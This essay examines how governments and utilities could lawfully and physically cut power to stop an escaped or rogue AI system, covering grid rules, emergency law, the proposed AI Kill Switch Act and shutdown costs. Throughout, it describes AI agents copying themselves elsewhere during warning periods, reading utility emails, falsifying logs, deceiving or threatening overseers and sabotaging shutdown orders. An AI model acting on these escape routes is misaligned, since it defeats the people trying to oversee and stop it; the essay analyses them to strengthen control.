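A notice period of 30 minutes or two hours before a power cut gives staff time to save their work, but it would also give an AI system time to copy itself elsewhere, which could take only minutes. Hydro-Québec may send its notice by email, which a system with access to the customer's email accounts could read before any employee did.

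A contract for stopping AI would have to set limits on power measured at the servers instead of at the utility's meter. For example, it could require that the current leaving the backup batteries for certain data halls fall to zero within five minutes, with the generators locked out. The Texas and Québec rules don't require this, but a utility or government could ask for it before agreeing to connect a new site.

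### Attaching AI conditions to a grid connection

A 2026 proposal by a writer on AI safety would add disclosure requirements to the connection process. Before a very large data center received power, its owner would have to disclose who controlled it, who its main customers were, whether it would train or run advanced models, and whether backup generators could keep it running through an emergency order. Outside auditors would check the answers, and the owner would report major changes in customers, chips or models after the site opened.

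The owner would then classify the site's work by how easily it could stop. A hypothetical 100-megawatt site might declare 60 megawatts of training that could stop within ten minutes, 35 megawatts of chatbots that could run at reduced capacity, and 5 megawatts of hospital systems that had to stay on. This list would help officials cut off the training without touching the hospital systems. To test whether the site could do this, staff would shut down the training halls while the generators were running, and an inspector would measure the current. Owners who passed could get a faster connection, more capacity or firmer service, and owners who refused could get less power or none.

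Governments already require some computing companies to provide information before or after they connect to the grid. The Texas Utilities Code provides for the registration of cryptocurrency mines (*Large Flexible Load Registration*). The European Union requires data centers of 500 kilowatts or more to report their energy use every year. In February 2026, Hydro-Québec proposed a separate rate for large data centers (*A new rate for data centres and a rate adjustment for blockchains*, 2026). These measures weaken the argument that a utility must treat all kinds of computing the same way, though none of them concerns dangerous AI.

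Texas set a stronger precedent in August 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting for a grid connection. Projects that failed to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community could be denied access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). ERCOT postponed the next stage of its connection process, which had been due to start four days later. White & Case note that the governor's letter didn't change any policy and that approvals still depended on existing law. Even so, the state held up the queue until data center owners answered its questions. It could fairly easily add a question about AI training, though checking the answers would be harder.

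### Objections to conditional access

The most obvious objection is that utilities know nothing about AI risk and can't judge whether a model might deceive its developers. Supporters answer that the utility wouldn't have to judge. It could wait for an AI agency's approval, just as utilities in many places wait for an electrical inspector's approval before connecting a new building.

This answer works only if a competent agency exists and can check what it certifies. Workloads are harder to check than wiring because a data center can change them overnight. Bitcoin mines are comparatively easy to classify because their specialized chips are useless for almost anything else, whereas the same AI chips can be used to train a new model one day and run an existing one for customers the next. The agency would therefore need access to the operator's records as well as its electrical equipment, and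 a government could misuse a list of AI customers for surveillance or political pressure.

Developers might also avoid the conditions by generating their own electricity or building in another country. Utility Dive reported that ERCOT has said sites with no grid connection would generally fall outside its process, although they might still have to register with the state. In the Goodnight case, a group of power companies and the gas producer BKV argued that strict curtailment terms could discourage data centers from locating beside power plants. These companies have a commercial interest in such projects, but the incentive they describe is real. If on-site power costs an AI company about 4 percent of its revenue, conditions that cost more than that could lead it to leave the grid. A government could partly prevent this by attaching the same conditions to air permits and gas connections.

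Companies would also bargain for easier terms. Texas proposed connection standards in March 2026 and adopted a softer version in September that dropped a non-refundable fee and extended deadlines (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). In the Goodnight case, Crusoe transferred the data center to a separate company, partly to keep the project's liabilities off its balance sheet. A fine may do little to deter a company that owns only one project, so a switch that the utility installs and tests before connection is more reliable than a promise to pay a penalty.

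Governments can also benefit from the bargaining, because developers want speed more than almost anything else. ERCOT already offers connection to customers who let it curtail their power when local lines are overloaded. Thomas estimates that opening a 100-megawatt site six months early is worth $500 million to $600 million in revenue. At that rate, shutting down the whole site for a one-hour test would cost about $114,000 to $137,000. A developer would have good reason to accept a yearly test in exchange for an earlier connection, provided the inspection didn't use up the time saved.

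## Who may lawfully order a power cut to stop an AI system

No American law clearly lets an official cut off a data center's electricity because of what its software is doing. The curtailment rules in Texas and elsewhere deal with shortages and overloaded lines. To stop an AI system, an official would have to stretch a law written for another purpose, persuade a judge to order the cutoff, or rely on the site's owner to cooperate.

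### The Brown University ladder

In a white paper published at Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab on October 28, 2026, Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the United States decided tomorrow to stop an escaped AI system by cutting its power, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". They studied American authority over sites that run finished models and did not cover international coordination.

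They arrange the possible responses as a ladder, ordered by how far the emergency has escalated. CSET's scheme instead sorts interventions by layer of technology.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | The developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it from the network and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | It holds accounts or passwords that nobody knows about |
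| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | The data center's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchange points, the landlord | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

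Colgan and colleagues put cutting grid power last because it is the least precise and most costly response. But shutting down a facility often means cutting its power too. On rung 4, the operator's own electricians can open the breakers downstream of the backup batteries, while on rung 6 a utility opens a breaker upstream of them.

A grid cut becomes relevant only when the earlier responses fail. According to the paper, this could happen because the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer, or people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable system could cause any of these failures by deceiving or threatening the people in charge. An adversarial system would try to cause all four at once, so their occurring together would not be a coincidence.

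The paper illustrates this with a medium-sized company that licenses a leading model, trains it further for commercial hacking work and runs it on leased machines in a shared data center. The original developer has no control over the modified agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself, extracts payments disguised as consulting fees, and sends its owner false logs to hide all this.

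Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderately dangerous agent because officials facing a threat to civilization might ignore the legal obstacles. The scenario is also realistic because it removes the developer, on whom most shutdown plans rely. The landlord could still disconnect the leased racks, so the case for a grid cut depends on the landlord refusing, being unreachable or also being compromised.

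The paper lists five ways a shutdown order could fail, including the difficulty of finding the agent, the backup power that kept Virginia's data centers running, and uncertainty about which laws and institutions apply. It calls the grid "at best a weak backstop" and describes the courts as the realistic route if private companies won't act. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) notes that a court order might take so long that the agent could copy itself elsewhere first. The paper acknowledges that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that moves faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

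The claim that officials could not act both quickly and lawfully is a strong one. The table compares the main powers they might try to use.

| Power | What it was written for | Who gives the order | Whether it reaches a private generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | War and electricity shortages | The Secretary of Energy | Yes, to make it run; probably not to stop it |
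| Federal Power Act, section 215A | Attacks on the grid and solar storms | The Secretary, after a written finding by the president | Possibly, if the AI system threatens the grid |
| State utility law | Fair prices and reliable service | The state utility commission | Usually not, if the plant serves only its owner |
| State disaster law | Storms, fires and similar emergencies | The governor | Possibly, if the governor can take over private property |
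| Building and fire codes | Fire, electrocution and collapse | A local official | Yes, if the equipment itself is dangerous |
| Search warrant | Criminal investigations | A judge, at investigators' request | Yes, if the warrant covers it |
| Injunction | Preventing unlawful harm | A judge, at a plaintiff's request | Yes, if the order binds its owner |

### Federal emergency powers over electricity

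Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935, applies during a war or in an emergency caused by a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, equipment, fuel or water, or "other causes". The Secretary of Energy may then order temporary connections between facilities, as well as whatever generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity would best meet the emergency. The Secretary doesn't have to hold a hearing or give notice first.

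The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2025) interprets this as permission to require "almost any change" to the electricity system for a limited time. On that reading, an order to stop delivering power to one building might be lawful, particularly in wartime, when the government doesn't need to show a shortage. But the wording better supports the opposite view, because it lists connections, generation and delivery but not disconnection, and a court would probably take "other causes" to mean other causes of electricity trouble. An AI system that was stealing from banks while the grid had plenty of power wouldn't obviously qualify.

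Past use of the power supports this. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government used it 22 times during the Second World War, seven times between 1945 and 1977, and not at all between 1977 and 2000. It then used the power for 17 events between 2000 and May 2025, 11 of which involved weather. Many of the orders let power plants exceed pollution limits so they could keep running.

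The government has recently interpreted section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act very broadly. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Department of Energy ordered a Michigan coal plant, J.H. Campbell, to stay open in May 2025, a week before its planned retirement. State and federal regulators had already decided that the region didn't need the plant. The department had never before issued such an order without a request from a utility, state or grid operator. The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026) criticizes the evidence for the emergency as thin, because the department relied on a seasonal forecast of "elevated risk" for the whole region.

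The Campbell order is some evidence that officials could act quickly. The utility rehired workers and bought coal at inflated prices while lawyers were still arguing over the order, so a legally doubtful order can take effect long before a court rules on it. But obeying an order to keep a plant open is less risky for a company than cutting off a customer. The section protects companies that break environmental rules to comply with an order, but it doesn't mention lawsuits by customers who lose power.

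Section 202(c) can also apply to private generators. During a heat wave on July 3, 2026, PJM asked to extend an emergency order covering backup power at data centers and other large sites, and the Secretary approved the extension the same day. The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) let PJM direct those generators and batteries to operate as a last resort before it cut off ordinary customers. The order covered equipment not connected to the grid, but exempted backup power at hospitals, emergency call centers, water plants and similar facilities.

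This order is a clear precedent for federal control over a data center's own generators, but it requires them to run, so that the site draws less from the grid while its computers keep working. In September the Department of Energy gave Duke Energy a similar power in the Carolinas, according to its *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026). A lawyer might argue that the power to require "such generation" as meets an emergency includes deciding which generators should stop, but that would be a new use of the law.

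Outside emergencies, federal regulators have little authority over private power plants. The U.S. Code generally excludes from their jurisdiction generating plants, local distribution lines, and lines carrying electricity that the owner consumes. According to Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*, FERC oversees connections to the interstate grid, while the states have jurisdiction over data centers as customers.

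Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, fits some AI emergencies much better. It applies when there is a present or imminent danger that a malicious act using electronic communication could disrupt systems essential to the grid and seriously affect its reliability. Once the president has identified such an emergency in writing, the Secretary may order whatever measures are necessary to protect or restore the grid. An order lasts up to 15 days. The Secretary can reissue it for up to 15 more days at a time, but only if the president states in writing each time that the emergency continues or that the measure is still required.

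These orders can bind any "owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure, wording the Code of Federal Regulations repeats. A large data center that draws power from the transmission grid is arguably a user. If an AI agent there were about to disable the grid's control systems, the Secretary could argue that stopping the servers, including those on backup power, was necessary to protect the grid. In the Brown scenario the agent has broken into utilities, so the Secretary might be able to use this authority. The Secretary could not use it if the agent had attacked only hospitals and banks, or if the site ran entirely on its own power and could not be called a user of the grid.

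### Other presidential powers

Declaring a national emergency lets a president use only the specific powers that Congress has granted in other laws. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for example, covers threats that come wholly or substantially from abroad, so it is a poor fit for an American company's model on American servers. Under a Second World War amendment to the Communications Act, a president who proclaims a war or threat of war can close wire communication facilities, which would help more with rung 5 of the ladder than with rung 6.

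In April 1952 President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most US steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no authority to do so without Congress, but the government had kept the mills for most of the eight weeks in between. Cutting power to an AI system might take only an hour. A later ruling couldn't undo the cut, though it could bring compensation or discourage the next president from ordering one.

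According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Department of Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. Lieu was arguing for a new law, so he had reason to emphasize the awkwardness. Still, the episode suggests that a government can act faster through the developer than through a utility. Acting through the developer wouldn't work in the Brown scenario, where the developer can't control the agent.

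### State and local officials

State utility commissions set prices, settle disputes and make sure utilities serve their customers. They can approve rules for disconnecting data centers, as Texas did at Goodnight, but those rules need to be in place before an emergency. A utility generally must serve everyone who pays and follows its terms. If a commission suddenly ordered it to drop one customer because of that customer's software, both the utility and the customer could object that the commission had exceeded its authority. In many states, a company that generates power only for itself isn't a utility.

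Governors have much broader powers in a disaster. Texas law includes a "cybersecurity event" in its definition of a disaster and lets the governor commandeer private property, with compensation, when necessary to cope with a disaster. On its face, this could cover a private power plant, its generators and the servers. No governor has tried to use the law that way, and a court might require a closer link between the property and the disaster. Still, the law gives serious reason to think state officials could act quickly. Other states' laws differ, so a governor's power to do this may depend on which state the data center is in.

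Local officials have some of the fastest legal means of cutting power. The International Building Code, a model code that most American states and cities have adopted in some form, lets a building official authorize disconnecting power to remove an immediate hazard to life or property. Fire codes contain similar provisions. An official can use them within minutes if smoke is coming from a battery room, and can also order a dangerous generator shut down.

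Fire inspectors' powers to cut electricity are meant for hazards in buildings, though. An AI agent on an electrically safe server may threaten lives in another state, and a fire inspector isn't trained to judge whether it does. The inspector would need a real electrical fault to order a cut, just as a grid operator needs a real shortage, but could then act regardless of what the servers were doing.

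American courts have also long accepted that an official may sometimes destroy private property to prevent a public disaster. When fire spread through San Francisco in December 1849, the city's chief official, John Geary, had a house blown up to stop it. The owner sued because he had lost the chance to save his belongings, and California's Supreme Court sided with Geary in 1853. If an official cut an AI system's power in a real emergency and was later sued, this doctrine might provide a defense. It doesn't oblige a utility engineer to obey the official's order, however.

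### Injunctions and search warrants

A federal court can issue a temporary restraining order, normally for up to 14 days, without hearing from the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The plaintiff must bring a valid legal claim, identify whom the order should bind and provide evidence, all of which are difficult if the agent has falsified its logs. The lawsuit over xAI's turbines went more than five months without an injunction, but it concerned air permits and pollution. An active cyberattack would give a judge much more reason to act quickly.

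In April 2011 the Justice Department sued the unknown people behind Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers that criminals used to steal banking details. A federal court in Connecticut quickly let the government replace the network's control servers and send infected machines a command to stop the program. The case shows that courts can authorize an unusual technical response to harmful software without knowing who operates it. But the Coreflood program stopped when it received the command, and an AI agent might not.

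A search warrant may be even more useful, because investigators can request one by telephone, sometimes get it within hours, and needn't warn the target. In April 2009 the FBI raided Core IP Networks, a data center company in Dallas, and seized equipment, which left about 50 businesses without access to their email and data. A federal judge refused one business's request to make the FBI return its servers at once. Agents with a suitable warrant could have an electrician open the breakers between the backup batteries and the racks, so generators wouldn't keep the computers running.

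A warrant may be hard to justify because it requires probable cause to search for evidence of a crime or for property used in one, and computer crime laws generally require a person who acted intentionally. If an agent broke into hospital computer systems without anyone telling it to, there may have been no crime. However, investigators don't have to settle whether there was a crime before they apply for a warrant, and somebody may well have intended at least part of what happened. In an emergency that threatens lives, investigators can sometimes enter without a warrant.

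Colgan and colleagues are right that nobody has a clear and dependable power to order a rapid grid cut, and they recognize that a court order could compel an unwilling operator. Their claim is too strong if "swiftly" means within a day and "within the law" includes warrants, disaster powers and an attack on the grid itself. It holds up well if officials have only an hour, don't know which building to enter, or insist on written authority before acting.

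### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on July 23, 2026, to give the government a clearer power over developers. A few days earlier, a pre-release OpenAI model called GPT-5.6 Sol had escaped from its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The bill was still in committee in mid-September, according to Hall.

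The bill covers AI systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power, valued at cloud market prices. At an illustrative rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 40 million chip-hours, which Colossus 1's 200,000 chips would provide in a little over eight days. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others as a service, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

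Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, would write the detailed rules and could update the definitions every year. The rules could provide for milder steps first, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version.

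The same Secretary could order a shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, on determining that any of these had happened outside structured testing:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
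- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended.

The bill defines its last trigger, loss of control, extremely broadly. An agent that ignored an instruction while editing a spreadsheet might count. Gruetzemacher's definition, by contrast, requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The main safeguard in the bill is that the order must be proportionate to the incident. The Secretary must also find that an incident "has occurred", so the emergency power doesn't clearly allow a shutdown to prevent the first one.

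A company that received an order would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights and records, and confirm that it had complied. Inspectors could then visit the site to check. Preserving the weights helps investigators but also allows somebody to run the model again. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could later go to a federal appeals court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Violating the emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million.

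Those penalties are large but not overwhelming for the biggest developers. At the low end of Thomas's revenue estimate, 730 megawatts of AI data centers bring in about $20 million a day. A company with several gigawatts would earn more by ignoring an order to shut everything down than it would pay in fines. But its executives would also have to consider lawsuits and their reputation, and the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the law.

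The U.S. House of Representatives bill never mentions electricity. It requires a result and lets the company choose the method, which could be a software command, disconnecting the network or opening a breaker. This is sensible, because the least disruptive method will vary. But the bill doesn't let the government give orders to a utility, pipeline company or landlord unless that business is itself a covered company.

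The bill would therefore do little in the Brown scenario. The medium-sized company probably earns less than $500 million from the agent. The original developer may be covered, but it has no control over the leased machines. At Thomas's $10 million per megawatt, a company could run 50 megawatts of AI servers, enough for about 3,000 copies of the 500-gigabyte example model, before reaching the revenue threshold. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system instead of how to stop it. This is slightly unfair to the bill, which does require a working shutdown capability, though only from the companies most likely to have one already.

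The bill might not have covered the incident that inspired it. Its definition of a covered company refers to technology that the company makes available to others, and GPT-5.6 Sol hadn't been released. The model also escaped during a test. The sponsors could reasonably answer that structured testing ended when the model left its test environment, and the Secretary could extend the definitions to unreleased models. Writing both points into the bill would be safer, since a company facing a shutdown would have good reason to dispute them.

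### Whether a mandated switch creates a new target

Supporters argue that the law should ensure that AI systems can be shut down. In the statement from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says that no law currently guarantees that companies can stop their most powerful models. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that companies that can monitor and stop their agents will be able to sell them for more demanding work. The sponsors also cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported the requirement. The poll is evidence of public demand, but few of those voters can have considered how a shutdown would work.

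Support comes from within AI companies as well as from campaigners. Hall reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised the idea of mandatory kill switches in September. According to Axios, OpenAI is working on "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such procedures would remove the delay while staff decide what to do, but an automated system could also interrupt service for millions of users by mistake.

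Some critics doubt that a single switch is the right idea. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hall that the switch metaphor reduces a web of connected technologies to one device. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers to think of a set of actions that can stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and says these depend on companies deciding beforehand how to respond. The bill's gradual measures partly meet this objection, as long as companies practice using them.

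A more serious criticism is that the switch itself would be dangerous. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that is disabling air traffic control and attacking the electricity grid, and argues that a mandated switch would cause disaster instead of preventing it. If hospitals, banks and airports come to rely on a few models, an enemy who could trigger the shutdown could disrupt them all without attacking each one separately.

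In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and remotely opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They used the same equipment the companies used to disconnect parts of their network. A remote power switch for data centers could be hijacked in the same way, so it would need strong protection, including against forged government orders.

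This is a good argument against connecting every AI data center to one button in Washington, but a weaker one against H.R. 9917, which would leave the controls with each company. Developers already have administrative accounts that can stop their models, and an attacker who stole those accounts could cause an outage today. The law might add some risk by requiring new controls or making their design more uniform. A hand-operated breaker that needs two people on site adds much less risk because nobody can open it over the internet, though it is slower.

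### Data centers in other countries

American officials can't order a foreign utility to disconnect a data center, but they may have more influence if an American company operates the data center. H.R. 9917 doesn't limit its shutdown orders to servers in the United States, so the government could order the company's headquarters to stop a model running in Ireland or Japan. Staff might be able to do so remotely within minutes. The host country could object, especially if its own hospitals used the model, and the order would be useless if an escaped agent had locked the company out.

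The simplest solution is for the host government to cut the power, which requires agreement about the evidence and a law that lets the government act. Britain's laws are stronger on paper than the Cabinet Office's rejection of a kill switch might suggest. Under the Energy Act 1976, ministers can prohibit the production, supply or use of electricity, including from private generators, but only in an emergency that affects fuel or electricity supplies. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations in a wider range of emergencies, and these can include confiscating property. The regulations lapse unless Parliament approves them within seven days. Ministers didn't use the 2004 Act's powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so they would probably hesitate to use them for one data center.

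Countries could prepare by exchanging emergency contacts, agreeing on what evidence would justify a request, and testing a shutdown together. The MIRI researchers' draft treaty goes much further, with shared inspections and limits on AI development. A modest agreement between two friendly countries would be easier to reach, and it might be enough to stop an escaped agent if both wanted it stopped. It wouldn't help if a government considered the system useful or denied that it was running.

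If agreement fails, a government can apply pressure by threatening sanctions, withholding new AI chips, or making a tested shutdown procedure a condition of selling them. The United States also has some direct control over electricity that crosses its borders. The U.S. Code requires federal approval to export electricity, and the government can change an approval for good cause after giving the parties an opportunity for a hearing. Restricting exports might influence a neighbor that needed the power, but it would not affect a data center in Asia. Reducing the flow into Canada or Mexico would affect the whole regional grid before it stopped a particular server. Pressure of any kind usually takes weeks or longer.

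The remaining option is sabotage. In 2025, some American writers proposed a strategy called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which governments would deter each other from using AI to gain a decisive advantage. A country that saw a rival getting close would first spy on the project and secretly interfere with its training. If that failed, it could attack the project's power supply or cooling, or bomb the data center. The idea borrows from nuclear deterrence, in which each side holds back because it expects the other to respond.

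This strategy works better against a large training site than against an escaped agent. The site is visible, training takes months, and even a temporary interruption can delay it. But an attack on a foreign power plant may not stop a data center with its own generators. Cyberattacks also need preparation. Stuxnet, the computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged roughly 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, but its creators had spent years developing it for that equipment.

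International law generally forbids one country from using force on another's territory, except in self-defense or with the approval of the United Nations Security Council. A government might also claim necessity, meaning that it had no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. In March 1967 the Liberian-registered oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. No country protested. Bombing a data center inside another country is a much harder case. The host would be more likely to treat it as an act of war, and a government trying to stop an escaped agent would lose the cooperation it needed to find any other copies there.

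## Why a working switch might not be used

An official who can cut all the power to a site in time, and is legally allowed to, may still decide not to. Cutting the power is sure to cause visible harm, while the harm it is meant to prevent may never happen. Everyone who loses a service will also know whom to blame.

### What else stops

A shared data center may run services for hospitals, banks and government offices alongside the system that officials want to stop. On September 26, 2025, a fire broke out at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries. The fire took down 709 government systems, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. People couldn't use their mobile identity cards or Government24, the main website for official documents. Families had trouble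 booking cremations, and companies couldn't reach the state's procurement system. Civil servants lost access to email and had to use private messaging apps. The South China Morning Post reported that the outage also affected the customs, police and fire agencies.

Recovery took 95 days, but that is too high an estimate for a power cut, because the fire destroyed equipment and the only copy of the files that officials kept on a government cloud drive. The undamaged systems are a better guide. Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems (Comprehensive)* gives an early count of 647 systems down, 551 of them with no direct damage. Staff still had to restart these 551 in sequence and check them. Three days after the fire, only 62 systems were working again, so at least 489 undamaged ones were still down.

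Cutting power to a whole region would stop water pumps, traffic lights and elevators as well as computers. Phone masts would follow as their batteries ran down. Unlike hospitals, most people who use a ventilator at home don't have a generator.

### Effects on the grid

Suddenly removing a very large load can also disturb the grid for everyone else. Customers' demand acts as a brake on the spinning generators in power plants. When much of it vanishes, they speed up, and the grid's frequency rises at an initial rate of roughly

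*f* × Δ*P* / (2 × *H* × *S*),

where *f* is the normal frequency, Δ*P* the lost demand and *S* the capacity of the running plants. *H* is how many seconds the energy stored in their rotation could supply their full output. Take a fairly small grid with 50,000 megawatts of running plants and an *H* of 4 seconds. If it lost 2,500 megawatts of data centers at once, the frequency would start rising by

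60 × 2,500 / (2 × 4 × 50,000) ≈ 0.38 hertz per second.

Power plants normally begin to reduce their output within seconds. If they react too slowly, protective equipment disconnects some of them to prevent damage. If too many disconnect, the surplus of power becomes a shortage, and the grid operator may have to cut power to homes.

The Virginia load losses show that a large interconnected grid can lose almost 4 gigawatts of load without a blackout, so disconnecting one 100-megawatt site would not threaten it. Switching off many sites at once on a smaller grid could cause a blackout, which operators could avoid by lowering the load in steps. At 100 megawatts a minute, lowering it by 2,500 megawatts would take 25 minutes. That is long enough for a model to copy itself elsewhere, so operators would need to disconnect the sites from the data network first.

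### Gruetzemacher's three classes

Gruetzemacher tries to match the response to the damage it would do. His framework has three severity classes, each with different measures for adversarial and accidental incidents.

| Class | How much disruption it allows | Against an adversarial system | In an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to one data center | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, human approval at checkpoints |
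| 1 | Serious restrictions on critical infrastructure | Shutting down computing clusters and networks | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing a national network |
| 2 | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutting down power and production | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

Cutting power to one data center belongs in Class 0, the mildest class. A Class 2 power shutdown could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

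For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic mechanisms that people install beforehand and can easily reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall too fast. They suit accidents because the problem is usually that systems are interacting too quickly, and a pause is often enough to stop it. A breaker that fails should leave the system disconnected.

An adversarial system may adapt to a pause, so the framework calls for deliberate escalation instead. Officials start with limited measures, seek higher-level approval for each more drastic one, and keep every measure in place until they verify that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher generally opposes automatic triggers for Class 2 because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe, but he might make an exception if people have lost the ability to act.

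He suggests moving up a class once the damage from the incident exceeds roughly what the stronger response would cause. This keeps officials from overreacting, but it could make them wait too long. The framework describes a short "self-exfiltration window", when a capable system has escaped but still depends on a few identifiable machines. A local shutdown works best then, even though the system may have done little damage. Officials should therefore compare the damage from a stronger response with the damage they expect without it, not only with the damage so far.

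Gruetzemacher also argues that stockpiling food and medicine and strengthening backup power would make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, because a shutdown would hurt fewer people. A more believable threat of shutdown might also deter a system that was planning to seize control. The first claim seems sound, but the second assumes that the system knows about the preparations and considers the threat when weighing its chances.

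### False alarms and missed alarms

Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *C* the cost of a shutdown, and *L* the loss if a real emergency continues. If a shutdown always works, it is worth ordering when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*.

Suppose a real emergency would cost $5 billion and shutting down one shared data center would cost $50 million. An official should then act on any alarm that is more than 1 percent likely to be real. If stopping the system meant shutting down a region at a cost of $2.5 billion, that threshold would rise to 50 percent. And if the regional shutdown had an even chance of working, it would never be worth ordering.

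Even a 1 percent chance that an alarm is real can be hard to reach when real emergencies are rare. Suppose a monitor checks a million agent sessions, of which one is dangerous. If it catches a dangerous session 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones, it raises an average of 0.9 real alarms and 1,000 false ones. Each alarm then has about a 0.09 percent chance of being real, and shutting down the data center in response to one would cost $50 million to prevent an expected loss of $4.5 million.

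Pausing only the suspicious session costs almost nothing, so the operator should do it every time. If an investigator then finds evidence that raises the probability of disaster to 10 percent, the expected loss is $500 million, which justifies a $50 million shutdown. Officials may still hesitate, because if the shutdown prevents the disaster, they can't point to one afterwards to defend their decision.

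### Falling back to weaker models

A provider can lower the cost of a shutdown by moving customers to a weaker model that it has more reason to trust. A bank's fraud checks, for example, could run on last year's model for a week. If this reduced the cost in the earlier example from $50 million to $10 million, an official could justify acting on an alarm with a 0.2 percent chance of being real.

A weaker fallback model needs its own chips and electricity. If it runs in the same building as the main model, cutting the power stops both. Customers also have to test it beforehand, because instructions written for one model may not work well on another. And it may share the flaw that caused the emergency, such as vulnerability to the same malicious prompt. Going back one generation might be tolerable, but if nobody trusted any model from the past five years, the fallback might have to be simpler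 software or people.

A March 2026 outage in the United Arab Emirates shows how much preparation matters. After an Iranian attack started a fire at an Amazon data center, the fire department shut off the power supply and the generators, 404 Media reported. Five hours later, Amazon was still waiting for permission to restore power, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted*. The ride-hailing company Careem and several payment apps recovered as services moved to Amazon sites abroad, but a large bank's app stayed down longer, EnterpriseAM reported. EnterpriseAM had to move its own pages and restore missing data by hand.

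In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) advises businesses to plan for an AI shutdown in the same way. An AI provider must also move its customers to another site without moving the dangerous model with them.

### The off-switch game

An AI system might also have reasons to accept or resist being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a simple model of a human and a robot. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants only what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

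Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, while being switched off is worth 0. Acting at once is then worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

A human who knows which case is true will allow the good action and veto the bad one, so waiting is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone, because it learns from a veto that the action would have been harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either beneficial or harmful.

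Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth

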